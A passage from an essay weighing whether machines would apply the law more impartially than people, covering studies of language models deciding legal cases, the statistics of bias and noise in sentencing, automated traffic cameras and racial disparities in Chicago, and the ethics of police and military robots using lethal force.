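In a second experiment, described in *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to an ordinary car accident. The choice could determine whether the victim's damages were capped. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, under which the law of the state where the accident happened applies, and others a flexible standard, under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute applies.

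In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran put the same problem to newer models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, followed the law in every case, though some other models did not. The judges had followed the law in 52 per cent of cases.

With two states to choose from, 52 per cent is hardly better than flipping a coin. Judges could reach that figure by choosing more or less at random, or by nearly always awarding full compensation, which would be correct in about half the cases if the law capped damages in the other half. The evidence partly supports the second explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), a summary of the experiment, reports some bias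 towards plaintiffs.

A larger experiment did not reproduce the main result of the war-crimes experiment, as it found no bias towards the more sympathetic party. Other experiments do show judges responding to sympathy. In one, described on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, judges were more likely to strike down a jail's policy of strip-searching all new inmates when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime.

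Posner and Saran use "error" for any departure from the law, but acknowledge that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using discretion that the standard grants. That could excuse some of the judges, but not those who ignored the fixed rule. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Law against fairness

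In both experiments the law gave a fairly clear answer. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examines cases where a legal rule conflicts with justice in the particular case. Its six experiments used short invented cases and comprised about 50,000 decisions. They compared laypeople, lawyers and judges with GPT-4o and two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

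Unlike the models, people balanced the law against justice. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their reasoning and their decisions. When told to decide by what was just, the models disregarded the rules. Having to give reasons or read precedents affected people but made little difference to the models.

Suppose a statute allows 30 days for an appeal, and a claimant spent all of them in a coma. A judge might look for a reading that lets her appeal but keeps the deadline for everyone else. A model that treats law and justice as alternatives would either turn her away or ignore the deadline. Instructing it to "follow the law" would produce something close to MacIntosh's rote conception of law, while "do justice" would leave hardly any law at all. Whoever writes the instruction would settle thousands of such cases at once.

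The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide. In related experiments described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes waived their contractual rights or shared a loss when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally correct. These results suggest that the rigidity does not come only from following instructions.

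Newer models seem less rigid. For *JusticeAxis* (2026), Tu, Zhang and colleagues collected real criminal cases from 18 countries, and lawyers prepared three judgments for each. The first was the court's own, the second applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and the third argued from the circumstances without a proper legal basis. Models then decided 128 of the cases using the evidence, the possible statutes and comparable precedents. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model's outcome was closest to each judgment.

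| Model | The court's judgment | Rigid judgment | Ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84 | 12 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 20 | 45 |

The first four are commercial models from 2026, and the last three are models that anyone can download. GPT-5.6 missed the court's judgment in only eight cases, and in seven of those it was too rigid. So the formalism that Posner and Saran found in 2025 still shows in the best models' mistakes, but it no longer describes most of their decisions. One limitation of the test is that it treats whatever the court did as the right answer, so a model that had absorbed the courts' prejudices would score well. The recordings of these cases were also public, so some models may have been trained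 on them, although Tu and colleagues changed the names.

### Bias, noise and a sentencing example

These comparisons mix bias with noise, and a formula separates the two. Let θ be the right sentence for an offence, in months, and S the sentence a defendant actually gets, which depends on who decides. Let μ be the average of S. The error S − θ has two parts:

S − θ = (S − μ) + (μ − θ)

The first part is how far this sentence falls from the average one, and the second is how far the average falls from the right one. If we square both sides and average over all the sentences, the cross term disappears, because the deviations from the average cancel out. That leaves:

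E[(S − θ)²] = (μ − θ)² + Var(S)

In words, the expected squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance, which is the square of the spread.

Suppose human judges give sentences that are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months. Their expected squared error is 0² + 6² = 36. A machine gives sentences that are 4 months too long on average, with a standard deviation of 1 month, so its expected squared error is 4² + 1² = 17. The machine's squared error is less than half the judges', but its sentences are almost always too long.

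Whether that makes the machine better depends on which errors we most want to avoid. Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight and treats sentences that are too long the same as sentences that are too short. If the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, then out of 1,000 defendants, about half would serve a total of about 2,400 months more than they deserve, and the other half about 2,400 months less. The machine would give almost everyone too long a sentence, for a total of 4,000 undeserved months. Anyone who thinks it worse to imprison people for too long than for too short a time could reasonably prefer the judges.

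Bias and noise also need different remedies:

| Who decides | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| The average of three independent judges | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| The machine | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| The machine, with 4 months taken off every sentence | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging three judges' sentences is enough to be more accurate than the machine. Averaging a thousand runs of the machine would not reduce its bias. Subtracting 4 months from its sentences would remove the bias, but only if someone knew how large the bias was, and for real crimes nobody can look up the right sentence.

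*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude models with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study infers that the models must be closer to any plausible correct sentence. This does not follow, because measuring everyone against the judges' average makes the judges unbiased by definition. Suppose the judges' sentences average 36 months with a standard deviation of 6, and the machine's average 40 with a standard deviation of 1. If the correct sentence is 30 months, the expected squared error is 6² + 6² = 72 for the judges and 10² + 1² = 101 for the machine.

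A model can also be consistent in its own decisions and still disagree with other models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether to advise breaking a contract when a more profitable offer came along and the other party could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 always advised breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1, released the same month, did so 3.9 per cent of the time.

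Individual judges are fairly consistent with themselves too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple decision rules to the past cases of particular judges. The rules fitted to one judge were wrong in about 6 per cent of that judge's own cases, but much more often in other judges' cases, sometimes more than half the time. Much of the inconsistency in a legal system therefore comes from having many judges. Adopting a single model removes this inconsistency, as would sending every case to one judge, but someone still has to choose the model or the judge. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen similarly argue that judges' practice of consulting models on the ordinary meaning of legal words highlights the need for discretionary decisions.

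### Getting the law wrong

Consistency is worth little if the model is mistaken about the law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, and the Polish model Bielik on the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. All three did well enough on the 50 multiple-choice questions, but none passed the second part, which asks candidates to write a judgment. The models cited the wrong provisions, made things up and argued weakly.

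*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) shows the same gap in a much larger test, which put 1,042 questions to 15 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, got 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. When the models had to answer in their own words, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half the legal provisions they cited were correct. Answers that sounded more relevant also tended to be less correct.

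The models had no internet access, so they could not look up statutes. In *JusticeAxis*, where the models received the relevant statutes, the commercial ones did much better. Much of the weakness may therefore come from a lack of reference materials, which is easier to fix than poor reasoning. But the Polish models had a system for looking up the law and still failed.

Asking other models to check the answers does not solve the problem. Karp and colleagues found that model graders often disagreed with the official examiners. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade legal reasoning about European human rights cases. All three ranked the competing methods in the same order, but their scores for individual cases correlated only weakly with those of human graders (0.16 to 0.33). The human graders hardly agreed with one another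 on how comprehensive the answers were, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

Legal tests seldom have an indisputable answer. To get one, Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a term in a real contract and asked people and AI models to predict it from the rest. Experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and the models 88 per cent. Where the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, which was still better than any group of people. The models' errors tend towards the usual terms, so they most often fail people with unusual arrangements.

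### Treating people differently

An average bias of zero can hide a difference between groups, just as the average risk to civilians can. Suppose a machine gives men sentences that are 4 months too long and women sentences that are 4 months too short, and half the defendants are women. Its average bias is zero, and the 8-month gap between men and women appears in the formula as variance.

In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) looked for such a gap in a divorce case under Czech law, which makes no distinction between mothers and fathers. They asked four models how the parents should divide their time with the children. GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and Llama 3.3 from December 2024. In each run, either "Adam" or "Eve" had one serious fault, such as heavy drinking. They asked each question 20 times, then repeated the test with the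 names "Parent1" and "Parent2".

GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, gave a parent who repeatedly hurt the other parent an average of 1.94 per cent of the parenting time if the violent parent was Adam, and 22.22 per cent if it was Eve. It also favoured Eve on seven other faults, from depression to controlling the children's friendships. The parents differed in more than name, since Eve had taken parental leave and earned less. But when the names were removed, the parent in Eve's position did better on only five of the eight faults, and for violence the order reversed, with 14.71 per cent for Adam's counterpart and 5.26 per cent for Eve's.

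Harašta and colleagues present their results as exploratory, and the small number of runs justifies their caution. The model's answers about a violent Eve were inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Human courts may not be a neutral standard for comparison. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6 per cent of cases in 2012 and 64.5 per cent in 2024, and a model that favours Eve may have learned to do so from what people write about those courts.

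Newer models do very well at treating people equally when the comparison is explicit. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) presents models with two people who differ in race, and sometimes also in gender or age. In its criminal-justice scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, never treated the two differently when asked what should happen. When asked what does happen, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted unequal treatment in at least 90 per cent of scenarios, while GPT-5.5 predicted none.

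When a question shows a model two people side by side, the model can easily detect what the question is about. A bias may show only when cases are presented one at a time, as defendants are in court and as families were to GPT-5 nano. Katz and Zamir made their models less formalistic by asking them to predict what judges would do, but for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, questions about what really happens in court also bring out discrimination.

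Irrelevant factors other than race and gender can also influence judgments. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models from 2025 for the halo effect, in which one good quality makes us think well of someone in general. The effect was weaker in the models than in people, but the models had a stronger tendency to see victims as especially virtuous. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' views of what is "reasonable" generally match people's but favour governments and companies somewhat more, although its questions were not meant to detect this. If the finding holds up, it matters a great deal, because the rule of law is supposed to restrain governments.

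Newer models do not clearly make fewer errors of this kind. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) had models grade texts, not legal cases, and counted how often an irrelevant change altered the verdict. Across twelve tests, GPT-4o changed 8.7 verdicts in every 100 beyond what chance would explain. The median for models from 2026, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7.

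### Failing or good judgement?

Some of the differences between judges, which the calculations so far have treated as noise, may reflect knowledge. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) distinguishes information that a judge has and a machine lacks, such as a defendant's expression of remorse, from irrelevant influences such as tiredness. In the sentencing example, suppose that 25 of the judges' variance of 36 reflects real differences between defendants whose files look the same, and the other 11 is noise. The judges' expected squared error is then 11. The machine gives all these defendants nearly the same sentence, so the 25 is added to its expected squared error, which becomes 16 + 1 + 25 = 42.

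It is hard to establish which description fits real courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review studies that compare judges with programs at predicting outcomes such as reoffending, and find mixed results. In the experiments on judges, though, everyone given the same version of a case read the same file. The judges in the war-crimes appeal had no private knowledge of the defendant, so their decisions can't be defended on the grounds that they knew more.

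They could still say that sympathy was a good reason. It often is in sentencing, because the law commonly lets a judge consider why someone stole or whether he is sorry. But the judges in the strip-search case knew that their ruling would apply to every inmate, so how sympathetic the student seemed was irrelevant to whether the policy was constitutional. The war-crimes appeal also concerned a question of law, so it is closer to the strip-search case than to sentencing.

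One way to tell judgement from prejudice is to ask whether the judge would state the reason openly and apply it to the next similar case. A judge could say openly that a deadline cannot have been meant for people in a coma, and apply the same reasoning again. Liking one defendant more than another fails the test, and the judges in the war-crimes experiment did not give it as a reason. The judges who awarded full compensation despite a cap are harder to assess. Many people would agree that an injured person should recover the whole loss, but a legislature that imposes a cap has decided otherwise, and a judge who quietly ignores the cap overrides elected lawmakers.

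Posner asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, but that may be because students lack experience and independence, not because they follow precedent. His question shows that good judging requires more than formalism, but not that the experienced judges were right to depart from the law in these cases.

Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision, and the judges' written reasons were no better guide to their decisions. If a parent named Adam lost his children because of his name, the machine's answer would not show it. But his lawyer could run the case again with the name changed, a thousand times if necessary, and measure the difference. Nobody can do that with a judge, who would remember the case. This is a better argument for MacIntosh than the claim that machines have no bias, provided that the people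 the machine judges, or someone acting for them, have access to the model and may publish what they find.

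## Automated traffic enforcement and the police use of force

Governments have automated traffic enforcement further than most other policing, so it is a good test of MacIntosh's claim that machines would apply the law more impartially than officials do. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and a red-light camera system can do all three. The camera photographs a car that enters a junction after the light turns red. A computer then uses the number plate to look up the owner's address, and prints and posts the fine.

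### Where people make the choices

Before a camera can issue fines, someone has to decide what counts as an offence. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers almost three metres in 0.2 seconds, so the length of the grace period determines whether some drivers are fined. Someone also has to decide that the fine should go to the car's owner, who may not have been driving.

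The choice of sensor also affects who is fined. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) describes a system that reads a car's number plate as it enters and leaves a tunnel, calculates the car's average speed, and automatically issues a fine if that average is over the limit. Suppose the tunnel is 4 km long and the limit is 80 km/h. A driver who covers the first half at 100 km/h and the second at 60 km/h takes 3.2 minutes, averages 75 km/h, and is not fined. An ordinary speed camera one kilometre into the tunnel would have recorded him at 100 km/h.

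Officials set the penalties for offences that cameras detect. New York City charges $50 for a speeding offence caught on camera, however fast the car was going. Unlike a speeding ticket from a police officer, the offence does not count towards suspending the driver's licence. The same conduct therefore has different consequences depending on whether a camera or an officer detects it.

The last choice is how people can appeal. Hartzog and colleagues worry that an automated government can issue accusations at almost no cost, while each accused person has to spend their own time responding. If a city's cameras issue 500,000 tickets a year and 1 per cent are mistaken, 5,000 people have grounds for appeal. But a driver who would lose $80 in wages by attending a hearing will probably just pay a $50 fine, even if she is innocent.

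### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Turning a speed limit into a computer program might seem to need no judgement at all. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this for their 2013 paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and gave the data, along with the speed limits on the route, to 52 programmers. These were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. Each had two weeks to write a program, without collaborating, that would find violations and issue mock tickets. For this one drive, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*

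The programs differed so much partly because legislators had not imagined continuous measurement. A police officer with a speed gun checks a car once or twice, but a sensor in the car can check it every second. Suppose a driver goes 57 mph in a 55 mph zone for two minutes, slows down briefly, and then returns to 57 mph for a minute. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 180 tickets. One that counts each unbroken stretch of speeding issues two, and one that tolerates an extra 5 mph issues none. The programmers could defend any of these as an interpretation of the same speed limit. Strict enforcement would also penalise careful drivers, because the Prius exceeded the limit on hills even when its cruise control was set to it.

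Some of the student programmers had to implement the letter of the law, and many of them found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that others worked from a detailed specification checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer. The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

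Shay and colleagues concluded that a computer executes the code without bias, but that the code already contains its programmer's bias. Adopting one of the 52 programs would remove the noise, but everyone would be treated as severely or leniently as its programmer happened to choose.

A real city would not leave this choice to students with no legal training, but lawyers also disagree about how to turn law into code. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites an experiment in which legally trained people encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Their versions differed unless they had first agreed on the key terms. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (Escher et al.) also found considerable variation in how lawyers and programmers encoded a statute.

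An electoral law in New South Wales did not make clear how to transfer votes when several candidates were elected at the same count. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) reports that certified counting software implemented a defective reading of the law, which changed the result of a council election.

MacIntosh's reply that others can check fallible programmers' work also applies here. Shay and colleagues recommended setting up a standards body for these systems and letting outsiders examine the code. But whoever writes the specification decides how strict the law is, so an elected body should approve the specification.

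### Cameras and police in Chicago

A study published in June 2024 examined whether cameras or police officers treated drivers more equally in Chicago. The researchers estimated the racial make-up of the drivers on each street using mobile phone location data from 46 million trips. They compared this with about 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 camera tickets from 2019, according to the University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024).

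| Drivers on the road | Group measured | Share of camera tickets | Share of police stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are Black | Black drivers | About 54% | About 70% |
| Half are white | White drivers | Just under 50% | Under 20% |

On a road where half the drivers are Black, Black drivers get 54 per cent of the automated tickets and account for 70 per cent of police stops. A Black driver is therefore about 1.2 times as likely as another driver to get a ticket (54/46), but about 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by the police (70/30). The figures for Black drivers come from an article by the researchers for the University of Sydney (2024), and those for white drivers from Rutgers University's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police*.

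The cameras also help to rule out the explanation that police stopped Black drivers more often because they sped much more often, since the cameras should then have caught many more of them too. But police also stop people for broken lights, expired registrations and other offences a speed camera cannot detect. Some of these are more common among people with old cars, and officers may use a minor offence as a reason to search a car. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gap comes from individual officers' prejudice.

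The camera figures are also less certain than the police figures. Police reports record each driver's race, but the researchers had to estimate it from census data for camera tickets, as UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains. Census data describe the residents of an area, who may not be the people driving through it. The phone data also came from a single day in 2020, the year after the tickets and stops. Even so, only a very large error could account for the whole difference between 54 and 70 per cent.

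This is some of the best evidence for MacIntosh. A speed camera measures every passing car and cannot single out drivers for looking suspicious. Hartzog and colleagues recommend that a government that automates one stage of enforcement deliberately keep some inefficiency and human judgement at another. The Chicago figures suggest that the stage at which human judgement remains matters a great deal. An official who hears appeals can excuse a driver who was rushing to hospital, but an officer who chooses which cars to stop may bring back the disparity that the cameras reduced.

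### Equal treatment with unequal effects

The Chicago study compared drivers with others on the same road, so it could not show whether the city had put its cameras on the right roads. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 drivers who are equally likely to speed. The city puts eight cameras in one district and two in the other, and each camera issues 500 tickets a year to local drivers. The first district gets 4,000 tickets and the second 1,000, although every camera treats all passing cars alike.

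A 2022 ProPublica investigation found such a difference in Chicago. Between 2015 and 2019, households in mostly Black and Hispanic postcodes received camera tickets at about twice the rate of households in mostly white ones. This is compatible with the other study's results, because cameras can ticket the drivers on each road almost in proportion to their numbers while ticketing some neighbourhoods much more than others. Possible reasons include the locations of the cameras and the wide, straight roads in some neighbourhoods, which encourage speeding.

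Automation also makes enforcement cheap enough to do much more of it. Washington, DC issued more than 580,000 automated speeding tickets in 2013, compared with 80,000 tickets from police officers, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center. Suppose a city had these totals, half its drivers were Black, and its tickets followed the proportions in the Chicago study. With police officers alone, Black drivers would get 56,000 tickets, or 70 per cent. Adding the cameras would make ticketing much more equal, reducing their share to 56 per cent, but it would also increase their tickets more than sixfold, to about 369,000.

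The same fine can also burden some drivers more than others. A $100 fine may cost one driver an hour's pay and another a whole day's. If the city adds a penalty for late payment, the poorer driver is more likely to owe that too. A city could reduce this inequality by linking fines to income, without changing the cameras.

Issuing more tickets in one neighbourhood can be fair, because the people who live there may also be the ones whom speeding cars endanger. *Speeding into the Future*, a legal review, cites a study from Montgomery County, Maryland, where drivers were 62 per cent less likely to exceed the limit by more than 10 mph on roads with speed cameras. If four times as many pedestrians die in one district as in another, there is a good case for putting more cameras there. Choosing sites to raise money has no such justification. The city should also consider narrowing the roads, which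 slows cars without fining anyone.

Many Americans reject the cameras anyway. According to the same review, 18 states and 36 cities have banned speed or red-light cameras, and voters rejected them in 39 of 43 local elections. People oppose the cameras partly because they believe cities use the fines to raise revenue. Some voters presumably also want to keep speeding. But the suspicion about revenue is reasonable where a city keeps the money and does not explain how it chose the sites.

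### Why lethal force is different

Speeding, like illegal parking, is easy to measure, and a city can refund a mistaken fine. Neither advantage carries over to lethal force.

The law also gives police much less freedom to kill than it gives soldiers. In war, soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants because of their status, even if they are asleep or retreating. International standards allow police to kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. In *San Francisco Considers Allowing Law Enforcement Robots to Use Lethal Force* (Shapiro and Scott, 2022), Paul Scharre, who helped create American policy on autonomous weapons, says that the military's purpose in combat is to kill the enemy, but that this should not be the purpose of the police, who are there to protect citizens.

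This difference makes autonomous weapons harder to justify in policing. A military weapon can search for a target profile, such as the shape of a particular tank. No comparable profile exists for people the police may shoot, because nobody loses the right to life simply by belonging to a type. Suppose a man is holding a knife in a park. Whether an officer may shoot him depends on whether he is about to stab someone and whether talking, keeping a distance or using a stun gun could stop him. The answer can change from one second to the next, for instance if he drops the knife.

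Dangerous people are also rare among those the police encounter. Suppose a machine correctly classified 99 per cent of attackers and 99 per cent of everyone else. On a battlefield where half the people it observed were enemy fighters, 99 per cent of those it selected would be fighters. In a city where one person in 10,000 was about to attack someone, it would select about 100 innocent people for every attacker. If police sent it only to emergencies where one person in five was an attacker, the proportion of innocent people among those it selected would fall to about 4 per cent, which is still a higher rate of mistaken killings than any police force could accept.

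American law is looser than the international standard. As the New Statesman explains, the Supreme Court allows deadly force to prevent grave and imminent harm, judged from the perspective of a "reasonable officer on the scene". This standard allows somewhat for how events look to a person under pressure. It is unclear what would replace that perspective if a machine made the decision. A legislature could require the machine to do as well as a reasonable officer, or better, since the machine does not panic. Asaro, in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, asks whether robots could meet existing legal and moral requirements for police force, or whether the law would have to change.

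Asaro also considers how automation might affect racial discrimination in police violence. The Chicago results on speed cameras offer little reassurance, because a camera measures speed the same way whoever is driving, whereas no sensor measures how threatening someone is. A machine would have to learn to judge threat from examples, and if those came from police reports, it could learn to classify as dangerous the people whom officers had feared.

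Heyns, who objected to death by machine on grounds of dignity, argued in a 2016 article that the reasons to oppose autonomous weapons are even stronger in policing than in war. Police have a duty to protect the public, and he thought their decisions about force require more personal involvement than soldiers' do. He concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement.

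The duty to protect the public sets a very high standard, but a perfectly working machine would meet it, so this part of the objection applies only to machines that fall short. The demand for personal involvement would apply even to a perfectly working machine, but it needs support from an argument about dignity or mercy, because the difficulty of a decision does not show that a human has to make it.

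### A robot with no life to protect

The best argument for police robots is the one Wood reports for military robots, that a machine with no life to protect can wait for more information before it shoots. If a man reaches into his jacket, it can wait to see whether he takes out a gun or a phone. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, published a version of this argument about remotely controlled robots, whose operators are under no pressure to shoot first. *Policing Police Robots*, a 2016 article by the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, suggests that robots could reduce the danger to suspects as well as to officers.

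Self-defence cannot justify a police robot's use of force, just as it cannot justify a military robot's. In an interview for Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop*, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins says that if a suspect threatens only a robot, the case for lethal force is much weaker and may disappear. Suppose that of 100 justified police shootings, 70 were necessary only to save the officer who fired, and 30 to save someone else. If robots had taken the officers' places, only those 30 would still be justified.

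A robot's lack of fear is therefore a better reason to send it than to arm it. An unarmed robot could carry a telephone to a man who has barricaded himself in his house, or block a doorway while officers stay outside. Lethal force would remain an option mainly when the man threatened someone else, such as a hostage. Even then, a robot that can get close safely may give the police alternatives that an officer would not have, so they would have to show that those alternatives would fail.

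### Dallas, San Francisco and remote control

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas. After a long standoff, the police put about a pound of explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and detonated the explosive. It was the first time American police had deliberately used a robot to kill someone.

Officers chose the target, steered the robot and set off the explosive, so the robot was not an autonomous weapon. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, noted that American law generally treats lethal force the same way whether it comes from a remotely controlled robot or an officer's gun. A commentary from the Future of Life Institute compared the command to detonate with a sniper pulling a trigger, and found none of the accountability problems that autonomous weapons raise. A grand jury later considered the officers' conduct and could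 have charged them, but declined to.

It is harder to say whether the killing in Dallas was necessary. The police chief said that other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. That is a strong reason not to storm the building but a weaker reason to use explosives, since a robot that could deliver a bomb could perhaps have delivered tear gas. But Johnson was armed, had already killed five people and might have shot more while the police waited. The same disagreement would have arisen if an officer had thrown the explosive by hand.

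In 2022, San Francisco debated a general policy on when police could use robots to kill. Robophilosophy's *About Robots in Policing* quotes the draft, which would have allowed it when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other force option. This is weaker than a rule of last resort, because officers would have had to weigh the alternatives but not rule them out. The draft also counted danger to officers, which sending a robot is supposed to reduce. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three in November, then reversed its decision a week later after protests.

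Many news reports called these machines "killer robots", but Scharre pointed out that police robots were not autonomous. The San Francisco dispute was about whether police should be able to kill from a safe distance. Banning autonomous weapons would not have settled it, and allowing police to use force with remotely controlled robots would not have let machines choose their targets.

Police mostly use robots for tasks that don't involve force. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) lists finding missing people, reaching barricaded suspects and collecting evidence, and describes the use of force as rare. In 2025 and 2026 a growing number of American police departments sent camera drones to emergency calls ahead of their officers. Some of these drones can fly to an address by themselves, which automates navigation but not the decision to use force. *Robocops to the Rescue?* (2025) considers a more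 ambitious role for robots, as an answer to police misconduct. The Chicago figures somewhat support that idea for routine traffic enforcement, but they are not evidence about armed robots.

Police also have less need for autonomy than armies, which worry about jammed radio links and the speed of combat. In Dallas the police had a working link and hours to decide. A gunman in a school is a harder case, because he may kill several children before an operator can react. An automatic gun in the corridor might stop him sooner, but it would also monitor hundreds of children every day for years, in a building where a gunman will almost certainly never appear. Even a tiny rate of false alarms could make the gun more dangerous than the attack it was meant to prevent.

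## Whether machines would select targets more lawfully than soldiers

Soldiers raise false alarms too, and some of them harm civilians deliberately. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has built software meant to keep armed robots within the laws of war, thinks machines could eventually break those laws less often than people do, though he does not expect them to be perfect. His standard is close to Simpson and Müller's first condition, that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would.

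### Arkin's six reasons

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives six reasons to hope that robots would select targets more lawfully than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that works through walls. It feels no fear or anger. It need not distort new information to fit earlier expectations. It can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. And a robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some of those crimes.

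Only some of these reasons favour letting the machine choose its targets. A remotely controlled robot has no life to protect either, soldiers can use better sensors themselves, and an unarmed robot could report crimes just as well. The case for autonomy therefore depends on the machine's lack of emotion, resistance to distorted evidence, and speed. A drone operator in Nevada should also be calmer than a soldier under fire, but Arkin worries that distance makes it easier for operators to forget that they are killing people.

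In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expects machines to outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, but "not soon and not easily". He wants armies to use the machines alongside soldiers, and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. The problems he calls unsolved include recognising who is a combatant and who is already out of the fight, which a weapon must be able to do to choose its targets lawfully among people.

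### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Much of Arkin's evidence about people comes from a 2006 survey by the US Army's mental health team. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq and was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The table shows some of the results, as Arkin and Wood report them.

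| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had harmed a non-combatant unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |
| Had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond | 28% | 31% |

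About 17 per cent thought that troops should treat every non-combatant as an insurgent, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Wood reports that angry troops were seven times as likely to use unnecessary violence against non-combatants, and that troops who had lost someone in their unit were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to commit misconduct.

These results support Arkin's claim that emotion leads soldiers to break the rules, but they do not give a rate of unlawful attacks to compare with a machine's, because the survey asked about opinions, beatings and damaged property. Much of that misconduct probably happened at checkpoints and during house searches, and an army with autonomous weapons would still need people for both. Clearer orders may also be a cheaper remedy than autonomous weapons, since more than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the marines did not agree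 that their superiors had made it clear that they must not mistreat non-combatants.

Some of Arkin's other figures are weaker. He cites a study of Vietnam in which every man in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or helped murder non-combatants, but these figures combine witnesses with killers. He also cites S. L. A. Marshall's interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that only 15 per cent had fired at the enemy although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since doubted Marshall's methods. Even if the figure is right, failing to shoot an enemy does not break the laws of war, and Leveringhaus would count some of it as mercy.

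### Heller's tired soldier

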